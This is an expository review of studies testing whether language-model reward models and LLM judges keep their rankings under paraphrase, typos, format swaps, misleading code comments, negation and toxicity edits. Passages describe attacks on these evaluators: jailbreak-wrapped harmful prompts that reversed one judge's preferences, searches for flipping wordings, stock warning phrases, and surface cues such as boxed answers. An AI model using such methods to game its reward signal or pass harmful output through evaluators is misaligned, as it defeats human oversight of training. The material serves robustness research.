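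For real reward models, naive estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much larger than RATE's, while those for sentiment were smaller. The researchers suggest that reward models' apparent preference for long responses may come mainly from naive evaluation. The correlations between length and score in Wu's label-swapping experiment are also naive estimates, so they don't show how much a score would rise if only the response's length increased.

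RATE estimates an average effect, so it doesn't measure how often an edit would flip a ranking. A large effect isn't necessarily a fault, since a reward model is supposed to respond to helpfulness.

### Contrastive explanations: which edits reverse a choice?

An average effect also doesn't explain why a model preferred one particular response. To explain individual choices, *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) edits the two responses and observes which edits reverse the model's choice. GPT-4o first picks out the words related to each of 15 attributes, such as harmlessness, clarity and relevance. It then rewrites the higher-scoring response to make it worse on one attribute at a time, and the lower-scoring response to make it better. The reward model compares each rewrite with the original version of the other response.

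A rewrite that flips the reward model's ranking of a pair is a counterfactual, and one that leaves the ranking unchanged is a semifactual. The share of pairs whose ranking flips when GPT-4o changes a given attribute shows how much the reward model's choices depend on that attribute.

In one example, a user asked about a phone number. One response declined to reveal private information, and the other tried to identify the number's owner. Two reward models, each with 0.4 billion parameters, preferred the refusal. Making the refusal less assertive or less appropriate in tone was enough to flip the older model's ranking. The newer model's ranking flipped only when GPT-4o changed how the refusal handled sensitive information or how informative it was. The researchers conclude that the newer model had a better basis for the same choice. Its training included harmlessness comparisons, unlike the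 older model's, and the model was also more sensitive to harmful content across the harmlessness dataset.

For 69% of pairs in the harmlessness data, the method found at least one worse version of the preferred response and at least one better version of the other response that each flipped the reward model's choice. When GPT-4o made random changes instead, the figure was 22%. These flips don't show that the reward model is unstable, because GPT-4o saw its scores and was told to make a response better or worse. A good reward model should change its choice when a harmless answer becomes harmful. The rewrites were also not always small. On the same data, their average word-level edit distance from the originals was 0.65, where 0 means no change.

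Such examples can also suggest a simpler test, in which a preference for the edited text is much easier to call a mistake. Jiang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o often made responses rude by inserting "the hell", and that some reward models scored the rude version higher. They collected 110 such cases and counted how often each model preferred the rude version. Two models with 8 billion parameters did so in 15% and 30% of cases, and three smaller models did so in between 51% and 75%.

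### Reward Auditor: has confidence fallen?

An edit can make a model less certain without flipping its ranking. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, test for this by converting each margin into the model's predicted probability that people prefer the chosen response. If $m_i$ is the margin for pair $i$ before the edit and $m_i'$ the margin after it, the loss of confidence is

$$\Delta_i = \sigma(m_i) - \sigma(m_i')$$

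The effect size is the average loss divided by the standard deviation of the losses. To check whether the loss could be due to chance, a program randomly reverses the signs of the $\Delta_i$ many times. If the edit has no systematic effect, gains and losses should be equally likely, so the reversed data should often show a loss as large as the real one. If $c$ of $B$ random versions do, the p-value is

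$$p = \frac{c+1}{B+1}$$

With 999 random versions, of which 4 match or exceed the real result, $p$ is 0.005.

Zang and colleagues tested ten kinds of edit on 26 models, which makes 260 tests. At a significance threshold of 5%, about 13 tests would look significant by chance even if no edit had a real effect. They therefore used a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results.

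On the chat questions of RM-Bench, a reward model benchmark, replacing words with synonyms significantly lowered the confidence of 20 of the 26 models, and translating the responses did so for 22. Emphasising the prompt with quotation marks and other formatting significantly affected only two. The paper's text puts the number of models that failed the audit at 21, but its table marks at least one significant loss for 22. The models were much steadier on mathematics and code than on chat and safety questions.

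The researchers also trained policies with five of the most stable reward models and five of the least stable, once on clean data and once on edited data. The less stable the reward model, the worse the policy trained on edited data did against the one trained on clean data (rank correlation −0.88). The correlation probably overstates how well the audit would predict results for a typical model, because it comes from only ten reward models chosen from the two extremes.

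The effect size alone doesn't show how much an edit changes confidence or how many rankings it flips. An average loss of 2 percentage points with a standard deviation of 5 gives an effect size of 0.4, and so does an average loss of 10 points with a standard deviation of 25. If an edit raises confidence on half the pairs and lowers it equally on the rest, the effect size is zero, even if many rankings flip.

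### Random edits, natural paraphrases and searches

Published flip rates can describe three very different situations. Some studies make random edits, such as typing errors. Others test a single natural paraphrase of each text. Others run a search, in which researchers keep trying edits on the same pair until one causes a flip.

Random edits are a poor substitute for paraphrases. When Wu and colleagues replaced a random letter in 30% of words, the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 fell by 5 percentage points, while paraphrasing lowered it by 16. For a larger Skywork model with 27 billion parameters, random letters lowered accuracy more than paraphrasing did, by 19 points compared with 15.

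A search produces much higher numbers because it has many chances to flip the ranking. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a search that uses the reward model's gradients to choose which words GPT-4o rewrites. It rewords both responses for up to 15 rounds and stops once the ranking flips. The search flipped the ranking on 41.0% of the HH-RLHF pairs that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had first ranked correctly.

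This doesn't mean that an ordinary paraphrase has a 41% chance of causing a flip. If each attempt has an independent probability $q$ of success, the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

With $q$ at 3% and 15 attempts, the result is 37%. The rounds of a real search aren't independent, because each starts from the previous round's text, and small changes of meaning can build up. The calculation still shows how a search can have a high success rate even when single edits have a low flip rate.

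The paper's second search adds a stock warning, such as "This response may be harmful or misleading", to the chosen response and stock praise to the rejected one. It tries up to five pairs of phrases on each pair of responses and counts a flip if any of them reverses the preference. This happened for 36.0% of the same response pairs. Such a warning might also change some readers' minds, so it is debatable whether all of these edits preserve meaning.

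The random and paraphrase rates better predict how a reward model will score ordinary users' text. A search rate matters more for training, where a policy tries many wordings and learns to repeat those that score well.

### Testing only pairs that start out correct

Both searches excluded pairs that the model had ranked wrongly before any edit. Excluding them is reasonable if the aim is to show that a correct preference can be lost, but it affects the results in several ways.

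These percentages are shares of the pairs that the model ranked correctly before the edit. The model above ranked 61.9% of 2,312 HH-RLHF pairs correctly, and the paraphrase search flipped 586 of them, which is 41.0% of the correct pairs but 25% of all pairs. The difference is larger for Beaver-7B, a safety-trained reward model, on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. Beaver-7B ranked only 14.4% of pairs correctly before the edit, and the stock phrases flipped 99.4% of those, or about 14% of all pairs.

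Selecting only pairs that were ranked correctly before the edit also means that accuracy starts at 100% and can only fall. If an edit moved margins up or down at random, every flipped ranking among these pairs would lower accuracy, whereas over all pairs, some wrong rankings would become right and offset some of the losses.

Comparisons between models also become less reliable, because each model is tested on a different set of pairs. A weak model may keep only a few pairs, and it may have ranked many of those correctly by luck, with margins close to zero. Reporting results for all pairs, with separate flip rates for those the model initially ranked correctly and incorrectly, would avoid these problems.

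The paper tests its methods for repairing reward models on pairs whose ranking the searches had flipped. Because the pairs were chosen this way, a model without repair is correct on 100% of the original pairs and 0% of the edited ones. The 0% is therefore not an estimate of how the model performs on edited text in general.

### How precise is a flip rate?

Suppose researchers apply one edit to each of 400 randomly chosen pairs and 12 rankings flip. The flip rate is 3%, but another sample of 400 would probably give a slightly different result. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty, and it works well for rates close to zero. With observed rate $\hat p$, sample size $n$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

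$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 12 flips in 400 pairs, the interval is centred on 3.4% and runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%. Even if no rankings had flipped, the interval would run from 0% to about 1%, so it wouldn't rule out a flip rate of 0.5%.

If a second model flips on 20 of the same 400 pairs, its rate is 5%, with an interval of 3.3% to 7.6%. The two intervals overlap a lot, so the data give only weak evidence that the first model flips less often. Since both models scored the same pairs, a more sensitive comparison would use the pairs on which only one of them flipped.

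The formula assumes that the 400 results are independent. If they came from 20 edits to each of 20 pairs, results from the same pair would tend to be alike, so the true uncertainty would be larger. The interval doesn't account for invalid edits either. If readers found that 5 of the 400 edits had changed the meaning, and all 5 had caused flips, removing them would leave 7 flips in 395 pairs, or 1.8%.

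## Do scores hold steady when only the wording changes?

Stray spaces and web links mostly don't change how reward models rank responses, but many models change their rankings when someone paraphrases the text or changes the format of an answer. The broadest evidence comes from reWordBench, a benchmark from Meta and MIT. Wu and colleagues edited the preference pairs in the original RewardBench in 28 ways that shouldn't change which response is better, then compared each model's ranking accuracy before and after each edit.

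### The edits and the models

In one pair, the prompt is "Name two animal species that live in the ocean", the chosen response is "Dolphin and shark", and the rejected response names three animals. Nine of the 28 edits put texts like these into a fixed template. They add ten quotation marks on each side, put spaces around every punctuation mark, or append a random Twitter handle, a web link or a meaningless phrase. Harsher templates copy the chosen response into the prompt with an instruction to ignore it, or encode the prompt in a cipher that shifts every letter along the alphabet.

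Another ten edits imitate noise in everyday text. One is a paraphrase by Llama 3 70B, which turned the example prompt into "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea" and the chosen response into "Shark and dolphin". Others translate the text into Spanish and back five times, convert it to speech and back, delete a word, or add one of five kinds of typo. Another replaces characters with lookalikes, such as the Cyrillic "е", which a reader can't tell from the Latin "e". Of the remaining nine edits, four change Python code, one changes maths answers, and four change prompts that ask for something harmful.

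Wu and colleagues took their models from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard on 2 December 2024. Seven were scalar models with 3 to 27 billion parameters. The other three were LLM judges trained for the task, one with 8 billion parameters and two with 70 billion. The published version of the paper adds OpenAI's GPT-4o, prompted to act as a judge.

### How far accuracy fell

For each of eight edits, the table gives the accuracy of one scalar model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, and the range of changes across all ten open models. The starting accuracy varies because each edit applies only to some parts of RewardBench.

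| Edit | Skywork model before | Skywork model after | Change across ten open models, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 91.6% | 90.9% | −2 to −1 |
| One word deleted from each text | 90.5% | 88.7% | −4 to +1 |
| Keyboard typos in 30% of words | 90.5% | 86.9% | −17 to +6 |
| Paraphrase | 90.5% | 75.0% | −16 to −8 |
| Translation into Spanish and back | 90.5% | 75.3% | −21 to −5 |
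| Lookalike characters | 90.5% | 58.8% | −39 to −20 |
| Swapped formats for maths answers | 95.3% | 72.7% | −23 to +1 |
| Misleading comments in code | 92.7% | 22.0% | −86 to −35 |

Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of every model. The ten open models lost 12 points on average, so at least 12% of their rankings flipped. GPT-4o lost about 7 points. Larger models were not clearly steadier. The two 70-billion-parameter judges lost 10 and 15 points, and the smallest scalar model lost 14.

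The effect of typos varied much more. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model lost 17 points from keyboard typos, while QRM-Llama3.1-8B gained 6. Before the edit, they ranked only 83% and 75% of the pairs correctly, which is surprisingly low for models near the top of RewardBench. The way the researchers ran the models may partly explain these unusual results.

Wu and colleagues also report that the best scalar model lost its lead under 18 of the 28 edits. Their appendix shows that the leader before the edit varied, because the edits apply to different parts of RewardBench. In three of the 18 cases, two models tied for first before the edit and one of them still led afterwards, so a stricter count would be 15. Some new leads were also tiny, such as half a point after translation into Spanish and back. Even so, the leaderboard is a poor guide to which model will do best on reworded text.

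### Swapped maths formats and misleading comments

The maths result in the table comes from a formatting difference in RewardBench. In its maths pairs, the correct solution always puts the final answer in a box, and the incorrect one always puts it under the heading "Answer". A model could therefore do well by preferring boxed answers, without checking the maths. Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the reasoning or the answers.

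The Skywork model's accuracy fell from 95.3% to 72.7%, a net loss of about 100 of the 447 pairs. Format wasn't the only thing affecting its scores, since accuracy would then have fallen close to zero. But a box hardly matters to a reader who wants the right answer, so the drop is strong evidence that the model had learned to reward a surface feature. GPT-4o fell from 79% to 59%, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to models trained specifically to score responses. InternLM2-20B-Reward, another scalar model, stayed at about 94%, so the weakness isn't inevitable.

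The code edits had even larger effects. The researchers added comments, which don't change how a program runs. They put the comment "bad" on every line of the correct program and "good" on every line of the incorrect one. Eight of the eleven models then ranked fewer than half the pairs correctly. The lowest accuracy was 10%, which means that model gave a higher score to the incorrect program in about 90% of pairs.

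When both programs carried the comment "bad", most models lost less than 8 points, so the presence of comments mattered much less than the difference between them. Someone choosing between the programs might dislike the misleading comments, but should still prefer the code that works.

In another test, the researchers pasted the incorrect program after the correct one, and vice versa. The pasted code never runs, because each original program ends before reaching it. Eight of the eleven models again ranked fewer than half of the pairs correctly. Four of these ranked 45% to 49% correctly, which is indistinguishable from guessing with only 164 pairs. Three others ranked only 13% to 21% correctly, so they usually gave the higher score to the version that starts with the incorrect program.

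### Which edits really preserve meaning?

A drop in accuracy is a fault in the reward model only if the better response is still better after the edit. Heavy typos make a response look careless, and people might reasonably like it less. Wu and colleagues usually edit both responses in the same way, so that any reasonable penalty applies to both.

This precaution doesn't help when an edit damages the content. After conversion to speech and back, "Dolphin and shark" became "Dolphin in Shark", which no longer answers the question properly. The cipher edits keep the meaning in principle, but they also test whether a model can decode the prompt. An example in the preprint's appendix describes the two-letter shift as a shift of 13, although the sample message beside it is correct. One scalar model's accuracy fell from 92% to 19% on the two-letter shift, but that is weak evidence of how it would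 handle an ordinary change of wording.

Prompts that include the chosen response and tell the model to ignore it are also debatable. One model's accuracy fell from 87% to 44% when this text came before the real question. A person might also hesitate over a response that repeats exactly what the user said to ignore, even though it is still the better answer.

Paraphrasing is the most important case because users and language models often express the same idea in different words. The paraphrasing model occasionally changed the meaning. It may also have made a well-written response and a clumsy one sound more alike, which would give a reader less reason to choose between them.

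It is possible to estimate how common such failures would have to be. Suppose a model ranks 90% of pairs correctly, and paraphrasing removes the difference in quality from a share $u$ of them. If the model can only guess on those pairs, its accuracy falls by

$$u\,(0.90 - 0.50) = 0.4u$$

A 12-point drop would then require $u$ to be 30%. Failures at that rate would probably have been noticeable in the researchers' small manual checks, so bad paraphrases may explain part of the drop but are unlikely to explain all of it.

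Text with lookalike characters looks the same to a reader, so its meaning clearly hasn't changed, but the model receives character codes it rarely saw in training. The large drops in score matter for scanned documents, where such errors occur naturally, and for anyone who deliberately disguises text, but they are weak evidence about ordinary rewording.

### Harmful requests in disguise

In some RewardBench pairs, the prompt is a harmful request, the chosen response refuses and the rejected one complies. Wu and colleagues placed these requests inside four popular jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get chatbots to ignore their safety rules, and left the responses unchanged. The edits change what the prompt says, since a jailbreak explicitly asks for compliance, but they don't make the harmful response any safer. A model that is supposed to reward safe behaviour should still prefer the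 refusal.

The results ranged from almost no effect to a near-total reversal:

| Model | Original prompts | Lowest accuracy with a jailbreak | Highest accuracy with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B (judge) | 91% | 90% | 96% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 (scalar) | 91% | 87% | 95% |
| GPT-4o (judge) | 91% | 78% | 88% |
| GRM-Llama3-8B (scalar) | 89% | 39% | 58% |
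| InternLM2-20B-Reward (scalar) | 87% | 32% | 88% |
| Self-taught-evaluator-llama3.1-70B (judge) | 91% | 8% | 67% |

With one jailbreak, the 70-billion-parameter judge preferred the harmful response in 92% of pairs. It may have followed the instructions in the prompt instead of evaluating the responses. But other judges were much steadier, and some scalar models also did badly, so the type of model doesn't explain the difference.

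Several models became more accurate with some jailbreaks, perhaps because the suspicious wording made a refusal look more appropriate. An average over the four jailbreaks would hide the worst results, which matter because someone trying to get a harmful response past a reward model could use whichever jailbreak works. InternLM2-20B-Reward's accuracy barely changed with two of the jailbreaks but fell below 50% with the other two.

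### Score changes that rankings hide

A model's scores can change a lot even if its rankings don't. Wu and colleagues found large score changes under some edits that had little effect on accuracy, so they call the accuracy results a lower bound on the impact of the edits. The size of these changes is hard to judge because the researchers had rescaled the scores.

If an edit lowers both scores in a pair by 1.5, the ranking stays the same and reWordBench records no error. But if only the chosen response were edited, and it had originally led by 1.0, it would now score below the rejected response.

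In practice, responses rarely share the same wording. In best-of-n sampling, for example, one candidate might contain a typo or an unusual format while the others don't. A penalty that cancels out when both responses have the same edit could then determine which candidate scores highest.

### Are newer reward models steadier?

Studies of newer reward models show no clear sign that these models have become steadier under rewording. The studies use different edits and measures from reWordBench, so their numbers can't be compared directly with its results. The closest match is the audit by Zang and colleagues, which measures loss of confidence in the chosen response. It includes three generations of the same Skywork model, the third from 2025. In the table, a positive effect size means the edit lowered the model's confidence, and a negative one means confidence rose.

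| Edit | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | v0.2 | V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms in the responses | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Responses translated | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Typos in the prompt | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Random web link after the prompt | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Responses put into Markdown format | 0.23 | 0.26 | −0.49 |

The effect of synonyms did not shrink from one generation to the next. Markdown, a simple way to add headings and lists, had previously lowered confidence in the chosen response but raised it in the newest model, so that model is still sensitive to formatting. These effect sizes are not percentage points of confidence or flip rates.

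The audit does support the finding that minor clutter has little effect. Extra spaces around punctuation significantly lowered the confidence of only 3 of the 26 models. But its results for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter v0.2 model are very different from reWordBench's. None of the ten edits significantly affected that model in the audit, while typos lowered its accuracy by up to 19 points in reWordBench. One likely reason is that Zang and colleagues put typos only in the prompt, while Wu and colleagues also put them in the responses.

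Rewording the prompt can change how a reward model ranks responses. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on 1,097 sets of four responses, each written in a different style. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt that made that style the best choice, such as a request for a formal definition or an explanation for teenagers. Language models then wrote two paraphrases of every prompt. Zhou and Li counted a reward model as consistent only if it ranked the four responses in the same order for all three versions of the prompt.

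The most accurate model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, ranked 70% of pairs correctly and was consistent in 58% of cases. This is a strict test, because four responses form six pairs and a single flip counts as a failure. If the six pairs were independent, 58% consistency would mean that each pair kept its order across all three prompts about 91% of the time:

$$0.58^{1/6} \approx 0.91$$

The pairs aren't independent, so this is only a rough conversion. The test may also be too harsh in another way, because each prompt makes one response the best choice but doesn't necessarily determine the order of the other three. A model could change their order without making a clear mistake.

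LLM judges that ranked all four responses at once were much less consistent. Zhou and Li report 10% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 16% for Qwen3-235B, although both are far larger than the Skywork model. Part of the gap may arise because the three less suitable responses have no clear order, so a judge could always pick the same winner and still fail the test by reordering the other three. The *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of tools for testing LLM judges, includes both paraphrases and edits that should reverse the verdict, so a judge can't pass by giving the same verdict every time.

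*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to rewrite every response in its benchmark with different vocabulary and sentence structure, and found that the reward models' preferences persisted. The responses differ in whether they meet a particular user's needs, so the better one may have had a large enough margin to survive rewording. The comparison also uses average accuracy, which can hide flips in opposite directions.

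Newer models also remain vulnerable to searches for wording that causes a flip, as *Preference Instability in Reward Models* shows for the V2 Skywork model. A direct test of progress would run the original reWordBench edits on current models and report flips as well as accuracy. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) rebuilds the 28 edits, with GPT-4o writing the paraphrases, but uses them to compare training methods on newly trained models rather than to track successive releases.

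## Do scores respond when an edit changes meaning or toxicity?

Older reward models often failed to detect when a response answered the wrong question or contained a factual error. The best recent models detect most of the errors in a standard test, but researchers have rarely tested reward models on negation or on edits that replace a single word with its opposite. Toxic language usually lowers a score, sometimes even when a response describes an offensive idea only to explain it.

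### Similar prompts that need different answers

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, tested reward models on pairs of prompts that look alike but need different answers. In one pair, the first prompt asks what RAM stands for in computing and the second asks what ROM stands for. In another, the first asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow) and the second asks for those in additive models (red, green and blue). The researchers drew the pairs from four public datasets covering question answering, translation, summaries and paraphrases, using a text-similarity model to select prompts that were similar but not equivalent.

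Each prompt came with a response that people had preferred, which allowed two tests. In the response test, the reward model is given one prompt and should score that prompt's own response above the other prompt's response. In the prompt test, it is given one response and should score it higher with its own prompt than with the other prompt. The reward models had 7 billion parameters and started from the first version of Llama.

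| | Response test | Prompt test |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Reward models | 53.6% | 49.4% |
| People without search tools | 82.8% | 81.7% |
| People with search tools | 96.3% | 96.1% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 96.0% |

The figures for people without search tools come from three of the researchers, who voted on 100 random examples. Their mistakes seem to have come mostly from a lack of knowledge, since access to search engines and translation tools removed most of them.

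The reward models were right 75.6% of the time on ordinary pairs from the same four datasets, where a model can often succeed by picking the better-written response. In the new test, each response is a good answer to one of the two prompts, so general quality helps little. The reward model ranked only 47.7% of the summary pairs correctly, even though some pairs were easy to tell apart. In one pair, the first summary describes a woman who lost her home in a storm on Staten Island, and the second describes an English couple who had a baby through IVF.

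The prompt test is less fair than the response test, because scores for different prompts have no common zero. If $a$ is the right response to prompt $A$ and $b$ the right response to prompt $B$, a fairer measure is the sum of two margins:

$$\big[r(A,a) - r(A,b)\big] + \big[r(B,b) - r(B,a)\big]$$

The offsets $f(x)$ of both prompts cancel, and so does any bonus that a response gets on every prompt, for example for being well written. The sum is positive only if the model gives the correct combinations a higher total score than the swapped ones.

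Shen and colleagues tried two remedies. The first replaces words in the training responses with synonyms, makes five versions of each example and trains on the one that differs most usefully from the rest. The second averages a response's score with the scores of very similar training examples. Together they raised accuracy only to 57.3% on the response test and 54.1% on the prompt test. Accuracy may have stayed low because synonyms preserve meaning and so can't directly teach a model which differences matter. Adding pairs of similar prompts to the training data worked better, raising accuracy to 64.2% and 62.9%.

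To see whether this matters for RLHF, the researchers trained two policies to answer questions from the website Stack Exchange. The first learned from a standard reward model, and the second from a reward model also trained on pairs of similar prompts. Human raters compared their answers to 500 questions. They preferred the second policy's answer in 42.2% of cases and the first's in 31.1%, and were unsure about the rest. The second policy also had a higher average rating for usefulness (57.8% versus 50.9%), but the two policies' ratings for factual accuracy were nearly the same.

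This result would have been hard to predict from an ordinary benchmark, since the two reward models' accuracy on standard Stack Exchange pairs differed by only 0.6 points. The experiment compared only one policy of each kind, so some of the difference between the policies could be chance. The second reward model was also trained on more data, which might have helped in other ways.

### Responses with small factual errors

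A harder test keeps the prompt the same and changes a detail of the response. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box is both alive and dead until someone looks. A reward model with 8 billion parameters gave a score of 4.48 to a correct response, which calls this an illustration of quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the response wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. A longer version of the wrong response, with a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66, higher than the correct one.

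The example isn't perfect, because the thought experiment does entangle the cat with a radioactive atom. But the rest of the response describes superposition, so the original word fits much better, and a score difference of 0.01 is far too small to reflect that.

RM-Bench contains pairs of this kind in several styles. GPT-4o wrote a correct and an incorrect response to each prompt, then produced three versions of both: a short one, a detailed one in plain text and a detailed one in Markdown. Liu and colleagues report three kinds of accuracy:

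- **Normal**: both responses have the same style.
- **Easy**: the correct response has the more elaborate style.
- **Hard**: the incorrect response has the more elaborate style.

Normal accuracy comes closest to testing sensitivity to meaning. Hard accuracy also depends on how much the model rewards style. Suppose being correct adds $c$ to a response's score and an elaborate style adds $s$. The correct response's margin is then $c$ on a Normal pair, $c + s$ on an Easy pair and $c - s$ on a Hard pair. If $c$ is 0.4 and $s$ is 0.6, the model penalizes the error but still scores the incorrect response 0.2 higher on a Hard pair.

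Results have improved greatly since the benchmark appeared. The 2025 figures come from *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which introduced a family of models trained on 26 million preference pairs.

| Reward model | Year | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 2024 | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 2025 | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
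| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 2025 | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

In 2024, the Skywork model was the best of nearly 40 that Liu and colleagues tested, but it scored below chance on Hard pairs. An experimental version of the 2025 Llama model, trained on additional pairs with corrected labels, reached 96.9% on Normal pairs and 93.5% on Hard pairs. Size alone doesn't explain the progress, since the 2024 Nemotron model already had 340 billion parameters. The underlying language model seems to matter, because the two 2025 models with 8 billion parameters differ by more than nine points on Normal pairs.

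Not every new model has improved this much. The baseline in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model trained on an older set of preferences, scored 70.6% on Normal pairs and 42.4% on Hard ones. A method for reducing its bias towards style raised Hard accuracy by 10.2 points but Normal accuracy by only 0.6, so the model became less responsive to style but not much better at spotting errors.

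Models that write out their judgments haven't outscored the best scalar model either. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports that its judge with 27 billion parameters averages 91.5% across the three kinds of pair. A larger version, with 122 billion parameters, reached only 84.2%. The 2025 Llama model averages 92.8%.

### How small are the errors?

Most pairs in RM-Bench differ by more than a small edit. In mathematics and code, the incorrect response is a separate attempt by GPT-4o that failed a check. In safety, one response answers the request and the other refuses. Only the chat pairs are edits, in which GPT-4o inserted factual errors into a correct response and human annotators verified them. The paper's statistics list 129 chat prompts, but its text gives 183.

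Even the chat pairs differ in length as well as in the error. The detailed incorrect responses average 406 tokens and the correct ones 351, so a model that favors longer responses may choose the wrong one even when the formatting is the same. In 2024, the leading Skywork model averaged 69.5% on chat, 60.6% on mathematics, 54.5% on code and 95.7% on safety. Its good overall result therefore depended heavily on the safety pairs, which test whether a model can distinguish answers from refusals, a much easier task than noticing a changed fact.

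*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports accuracy for the three kinds of pair only as averages over all four domains, but it is possible to work out a minimum for chat. The domains count equally. If a model were perfect on the other three, an overall Normal accuracy of 95.0% would require its chat accuracy to be

$$4 \times 95.0\% - 3 \times 100\% = 80.0\%$$

The 2025 Llama model therefore ranks at least 80% of same-style chat pairs correctly, which is good evidence that it is sensitive to inserted errors. For the Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, the same calculation gives a minimum of 43%, so we can conclude almost nothing about its sensitivity.

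Liu and colleagues also examined Nemotron-340B-Reward, which was supposed to separate correctness from style by scoring correctness and verbosity separately. Its correctness scores clearly separated good responses from bad ones only in the safety domain. In mathematics and code, the scores for good and bad responses overlapped heavily, so they were a poor guide to whether an answer was correct.

It is less certain that a better RM-Bench result leads to a better policy. In a comparison of policies trained with four reward models, the correlation between RM-Bench results and performance on mathematics, code and safety tasks was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for the original RewardBench. With so few reward models, neither correlation was statistically significant.

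### Negation and single-word reversals

Adding "not" to a sentence is one of the smallest edits that can reverse its meaning, but few published tests appear to measure how reward models respond to negation. The *Judge Reliability Harness* includes edits that should reverse an LLM judge's verdict, and RM-Bench has some single-word edits, but neither isolates negation. Most of the evidence on negation comes from related systems.

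Before reward models became common, researchers trained similar models as metrics to score translations and summaries against a reference text. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) found that such metrics were insensitive to negation (*This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*). They wrote rules to negate sentences automatically, built a dataset with them and trained a new version of one metric on it. The new version was far better at recognising negated sentences and about as good as before on other kinds of edit. At least for that metric, the weakness came from the training data and could be fixed.

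Language models still make mistakes with negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases when a negation was added to the question. For example, a model might answer "Madrid" when asked which city is not the capital of Spain.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) suggests that negation does affect language models' predictions, even when they answer incorrectly. The models were nearly perfect on ordinary statements and much worse on negated ones, but adding the negation consistently shifted the probabilities towards the right answer, often by too little to make it the most likely. If a reward model inherits this behaviour from its underlying language model, adding "not" to a correct response would lower its score, but not always below that of a worse response.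 It may not inherit the behaviour, because training on preferences changes the model and judging a finished answer is a different task from producing one.

Christian and colleagues ran the closest test on reward models themselves, changing the question in their one-word experiment from the greatest thing ever to the worst. With the original question, scores were further apart among positive words than among negative ones. The negative question reversed this pattern, so the scores did respond to the change in the prompt. The reversal concerns how far apart the scores were, so it doesn't prove that every model ranked terrible things above wonderful ones when asked for the worst.

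A fair test of negation would need equal numbers of sentences that "not" makes true and sentences that it makes false. For example, "It is not safe to mix bleach with ammonia" is correct and should score higher than the same sentence without "not", while "It is not safe to mix flour with water" is wrong and should score lower. If the test used only the first kind, a model could pass by giving cautious language higher scores. With equal numbers of both, that model would get half of the pairs wrong.

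### What happens when an insult is removed?

Revel and colleagues found that training on HH-RLHF made a reward model favour harmless responses on average, but that doesn't show how much one insult changes a score. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) gives some examples from very small models.

Their study used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from a policy's behaviour to a reward that would explain it:

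1. The researchers took a toxicity classifier and reversed its sign, so that less toxic text scored higher. This was the reference model.
2. They used it to train two policies, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text.
3. They compared text from the trained policies with toxic text from before that training.
4. For each policy, they fitted a new reward model that scored the less toxic text higher. Only its last layer was trainable.

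If the method works, each recovered model should behave like the reference. To check this, Joselowitz and colleagues edited eight comments, which appear to come from discussions between Wikipedia editors, and scored them before and after. Here are six of their ten edits:

| Edit | Reference | 70M model | 410M model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult removed from a request to stop changing a page | 1.28 → 4.13 | 1.37 → 1.39 | −8.74 → −2.27 |
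| Obscene phrase removed from a remark about "geeks" | −3.23 → 2.26 | −1.34 → 2.70 | −9.29 → −2.02 |
| Insults added to a comment on a medieval ruler | 5.19 → −1.92 | 15.87 → 1.77 | 16.02 → −9.58 |
| Insults added to a comment on Serbs in Croatia | 2.42 → −3.14 | 11.50 → 0.77 | 11.04 → −18.43 |
| Polite notice about deleting a page paraphrased | 5.21 → 5.28 | 14.29 → 6.62 | 18.28 → 7.75 |
| Words of an obscene remark reordered | −3.23 → −3.20 | −0.87 → −1.18 | −40.66 → −24.09 |

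The reference model's scores changed as they should. Removing or adding insults changed them by between 2.85 and 7.11, and none of the paper's six paraphrases changed them by more than 0.23. The recovered models were much less consistent. Removing the insult from the first comment raised the 70M model's score by only 0.02. The same edit raised the 410M model's score by 6.47, but with that model a harmless paraphrase of the polite notice lowered the notice's score by 10.53.

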